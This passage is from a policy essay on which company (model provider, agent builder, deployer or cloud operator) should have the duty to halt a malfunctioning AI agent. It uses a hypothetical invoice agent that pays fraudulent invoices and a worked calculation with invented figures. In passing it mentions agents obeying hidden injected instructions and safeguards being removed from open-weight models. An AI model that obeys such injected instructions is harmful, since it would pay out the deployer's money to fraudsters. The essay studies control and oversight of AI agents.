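Mowshowitz made the opposite objection. He agreed that the bill did not require developers to shut down copies they don't control, but he thought this was the problem. Nobody could halt every copy of an open model that turned out to be dangerous, and the bill gave its developer an exemption that companies with hosted models did not receive. He thought that a developer that could not meet the bill's safety rules when releasing a model should not release it.

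The original developer cannot halt downloaded copies. How much this matters depends on who has them. C can stop its own copy of Muse Glimmer faster than Meta could have reacted to a complaint. A fraudster running a copy on his own hardware won't stop it, so his victims have to rely on their banks. If a model has a capability that could kill many people, stopping most of the copies may not be enough, so the developer's last real chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the weights. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to test how others might modify a model, including by removing its safeguards.

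### What happens when a licence ends

Some open-weight licences let the developer withdraw permission. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to Gemma models released before Gemma 4, allow Google to end the agreement if a user breaks the terms. The user must then stop using the model and delete every copy, including modified versions. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* and its earlier Llama 3.2 licence contain similar clauses.

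Google also reserves the right to restrict uses that it reasonably believes break the terms, "remotely or otherwise", but the terms describe no technical way to do this. Google could cut off a customer who uses Gemma on Google's servers, but it could not disable C's copy, because C's computer loads the file without first checking with Google's servers.

Termination therefore works only if the user complies. A company like B probably would, because it could be sued if it kept selling the agent, but a fraudster would ignore the termination. Google would also have to learn about the breach first, which is difficult when the model sends no data back. A malfunction such as the credit-note error may not be a breach.

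Some newer models have licences that do not restrict what people use them for. Google announced on 2 April 2026 that Gemma 4 would use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026), and Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer. Apache 2.0's copyright permission is irrevocable for those who follow its conditions. Google says the change lets developers build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google has given up very little power to shut down an agent in an emergency, since the old terms gave it no technical control, but it can no longer order an honest company to delete its copy because of what the agent does.

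A developer can still take the files off a download site. From January 2027, California will bar such sites from knowingly offering generative AI systems that lack certain required disclosures, according to the blog The Build. A similar rule could require sites to remove a model after a serious incident. That would slow the model's spread but would not affect existing copies. By April 2026, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

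## Arguments for one responsible company or several

A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has to stop its agent itself, because nobody else can. With a hosted model, the model developer, the deployer and the cloud operator can each halt part of the agent, so lawmakers have to decide whether to give one of them the whole duty or divide it among them.

Shavit and colleagues show why responsibility is hard to assign with an imaginary assistant whose user asks it to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. A more reliable model would have avoided the mistake, but so would an approval step in the agent's software, a user who made the purchases himself, or an airline that asked for a person's confirmation. Each party can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want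 at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, but they make no firm recommendation about which one.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Lawyers and economists have long asked the same question about ordinary accidents. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, and to act on that comparison. Their test, which relies on the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", makes that party pay for the accident even if it was not careless, so it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm. Under the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, the court makes the comparison itself.

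Under this rule, the responsible company depends on the failure. C is usually the cheapest preventer of a single fraudulent invoice, because its finance manager can call the bank in a few minutes, whereas A would have to find the right account and learn enough about C's suppliers to judge the payment. But if a fault in A's model makes thousands of agents obey hidden instructions, A is the cheapest preventer, because it can repair the model for much less than all those deployers would spend on watching for the fault.

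Calabresi and Hirschoff were writing about who pays after an accident, whereas a shutdown duty requires someone to act while the harm is still happening. A model developer might be able to prevent a type of fraud at the lowest cost through better training, but still be a poor choice to stop a fraud in progress outside business hours.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies economist Steven Shavell's later version of the rule to agents. If several companies can each reduce a harm, any company that faces no liability will probably invest too little in preventing it. Current law often has this effect because the employee who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the company that designed the faulty memory behind the error is not. In the invoice example, C's clerk could take the blame for approving a payment that B's software had matched to the wrong purchase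 order.

Cost is not the only way to choose. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides duties by four criteria:

- control, or who can change the part of the system that causes the harm;
- foreseeability, or who could reasonably expect the harm;
- benefit, or who profits from the system;
- capability, or who has the skills, money and technical access to act.

C's control over the bank credential is a reason to assign the duty to C, and A's control over the model is a reason to assign it to A. Teichmann assigns real-time intervention to whoever can carry it out, usually the deployer, because the model's developer cannot ensure that a person is watching every use. Foreseeability supports a different division, since A can expect its model to obey hidden instructions occasionally, but only C knows that its steel supplier has never had a bank account in another country.

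The benefit criterion resembles the rule that polluters should pay. In Teichmann's example, a bank that automates credit checks should spend some of the savings on supervising them. The capability criterion takes company size into account, since A employs researchers who can study a model's failures and C may have one finance manager who works office hours.

The four criteria can conflict, although Teichmann expects them to work together so that no company has to do something beyond its reach. At night, C controls the credential but has little capability to watch it, while A has the staff but no access to the credential. Control should come first for a shutdown duty, because a law can make C pay for a night service, but A cannot cancel a credential it has no access to.

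### The case for the model provider

Only a few companies train the models that most agents use, so a regulator could inspect them far more easily than thousands of manufacturers. A model developer can also compare requests from all its customers, and by withdrawing a faulty model it halts every copy that it serves. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some risks are easier to deal with in the model itself. If an agent might reveal sensitive training data, for example, one change by the model developer is more reliable than separate safeguards from every agent builder.

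*Deviant Machines* (2026) reaches a similar view through criminology, which assigns the duty to prevent a crime to whoever controls the offender, the target or the place. It treats the developer as the model's "handler", like a parent who keeps a teenager out of trouble. The developer has the main responsibility in most of the cases it studied, and in the largest incident the handler's control was missing. The developer is also responsible for training the model to stop safely, because the model cannot bear responsibility. But the paper gives deployers and testing partners duties too, such as isolating the system and monitoring it in real time. It therefore supports making the developer the main responsible company more than making it the only one.

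If A alone had the duty, it would also have to judge work it cannot see. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. To make up for this, A would have to read much more of its customers' data or cut them off on weaker evidence. Even then, its block on the Friday afternoon would have come too late for the 25 payments that had already gone through.

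The duty would also give a few companies a great deal of power. A provider that must halt dangerous agents could cite the duty to justify halting almost any agent, including a competitor's. OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor shows that commercial and safety reasons can be hard to separate.

### The case for the deployer

C knows what the agent is supposed to do and has the password to the bank account. If it stops the agent by mistake, the damage is mostly limited to its own late invoices. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that deployers have more operational control over agents than over other AI systems, because they set the agent's goals, limits and surroundings. If B sells the same agent to two manufacturers, and one only lets it read invoices while the other lets it pay €50,000 without approval,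 the second manufacturer has created most of the risk itself.

Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, sell AI services and would benefit if their customers bore more of the duties, but the point about control is still sound. Teichmann adds that if the law put every duty on providers, deployers might use AI recklessly because somebody else had certified it.

A deployer's duty works only if the deployer is honest and notices the problem. A fraudster will not stop his own agent, and an honest company may be too slow, because an agent can make many decisions at once. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) warns that people may be unable to monitor an agent in real time. For high-risk uses, it calls for rules that set minimum intervals for human checks and require records of the results. These checks would help with a recruitment agent that slowly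 develops a bias, but they would do little for C, where an hourly check could easily miss 25 payments that go out together at 4:05.

C's duty also covers only its own copy of the agent. If a bug in B's release makes the agent pay credit notes by mistake, every other customer has to discover the bug separately.

### The case for the agent builder

B decides which tools the model can use, what the agent remembers and when a person must approve an action. Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards this work, especially the "orchestration layer", the software that divides a task among several agents and collects their results. A mistake in this software can spread to every agent it coordinates.

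One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A bad update could disable a huge number of computers. But the agent might run on a small model that the EU's stricter model rules don't cover, and installing updates on personal computers is not on the list of high-risk uses. Having the company that assembled the agent deal with the risk once would be more efficient than asking every laptop owner to do it.

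*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports holding B responsible by describing how an agent works. The model recommends an action, but the software around it accepts the recommendation and activates the tool. If a tool returns false information, that software should reject it. The paper therefore calls the agent a "clear focal point for ultimate responsibility", acting on behalf of its designer. But it also allows an agreement to transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs, which weakens this conclusion. If B could do that with a standard contract, C would again have most of the duty.

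Hacker and Holweg also give reasons not to create new rules for builders. Much of the risk comes from the model, which the AI Act already covers, and many builders are small companies that would struggle with another set of requirements. EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability cover some of the remaining risk. Hacker and Holweg conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, though this could change as agents become more independent of any single model. Their proposals contain no separate shutdown duty, so they support examining B's software closely more than they support making B solely responsible.

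B may also be unable to shut down the agent. It cannot reach a copy on C's server without a remote setting, and it could go out of business while its customers keep using the agent.

### The case for layered duties

The fourth option is to require each company to be able to halt the part it controls. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, so Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop the agent at each one, together with emergency public powers over infrastructure.

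Perez had language models from two laboratories classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. When an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the missing element was mostly technical. With informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, somebody could often have intervened but lacked clear authority. The percentages are rough because the database contains only reported incidents and AI classified them. Still, the findings suggest that, for agents, a duty to build and maintain controls would help more than giving another official the power to order a halt.

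Layered duties can also cover information. Meyers and colleagues would keep one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, so that several companies don't repeat the same compliance work. Once the product is in use, Meyers and colleagues want "accountability across the value chain". Each company would have to make sure that it and the others had the information needed to follow the rules and resolve incidents. A victim could expect help from any of these companies.

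This would have helped on the Friday afternoon. If A had warned B when it blocked the key, and B had passed the warning to C at once, C could have cancelled the credential before the 25 payments went out.

If several companies share the duty, each may wait for another to act. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his clothes caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Such cases may be unusual, since a study that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. Companies, unlike bystanders, have contracts and staff on duty, but A could still easily assume that C was already talking to its bank, while C assumed that A's monitoring would catch anything serious.

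### When a second halt makes things worse

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a malfunctioning agent causes €2,000 of harm a minute, and only company C has a duty to stop it. In 90% of incidents, C stops it after 15 minutes. In the other 10%, nobody notices until the next day, 1,440 minutes after the start. The agent then runs for an average of 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1,440 = 157.5 minutes, causing an average of €315,000 of harm per incident.

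If A also has a duty to shut down the agent, A halts it after 120 minutes in half of the cases where C fails. In the other half, the agent runs for the full 1,440 minutes. The agent therefore runs for 780 minutes on average when C fails, and the overall average falls to 91.5 minutes.

But C may become less careful once it knows that A is watching. If C's reliability drops to 60%, the average rises to 321 minutes, and the two companies together do worse than C did alone.

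| Arrangement | Average time to halt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| C alone, 90% reliable | 157.5 minutes | €315,000 |
| C 90% reliable, with A as backup | 91.5 minutes | €183,000 |
| C 60% reliable, with A as backup | 321 minutes | €642,000 |
| C alone, 95% reliable | 86.25 minutes | €172,500 |

If C's reliability is *r* when A is there as a backup, the average time is 15*r* + 780(1 − *r*) minutes, which equals the original 157.5 minutes when *r* is about 0.81. A's duty reduces the harm only if C's reliability stays above that level.

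Having A as a backup can make C less reliable even if C is not lazy. Suppose C is considering a night service that costs €100,000 per incident and would raise its reliability from 90% to 95%. If C is on its own and bears the losses, the service saves it €142,500 per incident, which justifies the cost. With A as a backup, the service saves C only €76,500, less than it costs, because A would have caught some of the failures anyway.

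The last row of the table also matters for the cheapest-preventer rule, because raising C's reliability by five percentage points does slightly more good than adding A. If the night service costs less than A's monitoring, C should buy the service. But A can spread the cost of monitoring over thousands of customers, so A might be cheaper overall even if C is cheaper in this case.

### The cost of halting the wrong agent

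The calculation so far leaves out the harm a halt can do. Suppose A's only option is to block the key that B shares among 200 customers, and each customer loses €300 in delayed work. The block then costs €60,000 (again an invented figure), whether or not A was right about C.

If C will stop the agent within 15 minutes, an immediate block by A prevents at most €30,000 of harm, so A should wait even if it is certain that something is wrong. If C has not responded after two hours, the agent could run for another 22 hours and cause €2.64 million of harm. A block is then worthwhile even if A thinks the alert has only a 3% chance of being correct. This assumes that A's block ends the harm completely, which it would not if payments were already in the queue.

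False alarms also reduce the value of the backup. If C's reliability stays at 90%, A's help saves €132,000 per real incident, but more than about two mistaken blocks per real incident would cancel that saving. Each mistake would do far less damage if the company could block only C, which is a good argument for the customer labels that OpenAI recommends.

Who pays for mistakes also affects how many agents A blocks. Under terms like Anthropic's, B's customers bear the losses from a mistaken suspension and the model provider bears almost none. If the law then fined A for missing a dangerous agent, A would have a strong incentive to block too many. It would block too few if it had to pay for every mistaken block but faced no penalty for a missed fraud.

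*Delegation Rights* (2026) considers the related case of a website or other platform that refuses to deal with a customer's agent. It suggests making the platform liable for arbitrary refusals, for favouring its own products in the name of security, and for failing to log its reasons. Similar rules for A would help a court tell an honest mistake from an attack on a competitor. The paper presents this as one possible allocation of liability, since its economic model does not produce a single best one.

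### Making overlapping duties work

The simplest way to keep companies from waiting for each other is to agree on an order of responsibility. C would act first, because its halt affects the fewest people. If it did not respond within a set time, B would stop the agent where it could, and A would follow. D would come last because switching off a server also stops C's other software. A or B should act immediately if C appears to be the fraudster or if the same fault affects many customers. C should remain liable for its own delay even when A also fails to act. Otherwise, the backup will give C a reason to cut its night service.

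Chemical plants already do something similar. Trained operators shut the equipment down in sequence because, as Perez explains, an abrupt stop can cause the very leak it was meant to prevent. American safety rules require written procedures that set out when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for it. An agent needs a sequence too, and for C's invoices, someone should hold the queue and cancel the permission to pay before anyone blocks the model. But a plant usually has one operating company that can give orders to everyone on site, while A, B and C would have to agree on the sequence by contract. Perez found no law that provides for a halt at several of an agent's sites at once.

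Another remedy is a duty to give notice before revoking access, with an exception for emergencies such as fraud. China has adopted a version of this for AI services that imitate people. Under the rules Perez describes, in force since July 2026, providers must notify users before ending a service, but must restrict or stop it if they discover a major security threat, and must keep records of the threat. Without such records, nobody could check whether the suspensions A called emergencies really were.

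A might also hesitate to block B's key at 4:00 if a mistake could lead to 200 lawsuits. Legal protection for halts made in good faith would address that fear. Since 1996, American law has given websites similar protection when they remove material they honestly consider objectionable. A should be protected only if it uses the narrowest halt available, logs the reason and restores service promptly after a mistake. This protection would leave innocent customers with the loss, so A should at least refund what they paid for the service they did not receive.

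Lawmakers could also require fallback plans, but these often assume that only a few things will fail at once. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender whose chatbot fails on 1% of loan applications, which a small team handles by hand. If the chatbot fails completely, the team cannot keep up and lending stops. C's clerk could pay a few urgent invoices by hand, but not a whole month's worth. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed that a model can disappear for every customer on the same evening. A useful plan would list which payments C has to make by hand and who may approve them. It should not simply send everything to another company's model, because if A had halted the agent to stop a fraud, the switch would undo that halt.

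The companies would need to practise together to find out whether any of this works. The EU's rules for sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals require operators and public authorities to review and test their emergency plans at least every three years and revise them where necessary. In a drill for the invoice agent, A could block a test key without warning on a Friday evening. B would check that its software stops instead of switching models, and C would time how long its staff take to find the queue and cancel a test credential. A could not do this with every manufacturer, but it could practise with its largest agent builders, and they could practise with their customers. The drills would also produce a measured figure to replace the invented 90% in the calculation above. Lawmakers would need that figure to judge whether a second duty was likely to help.
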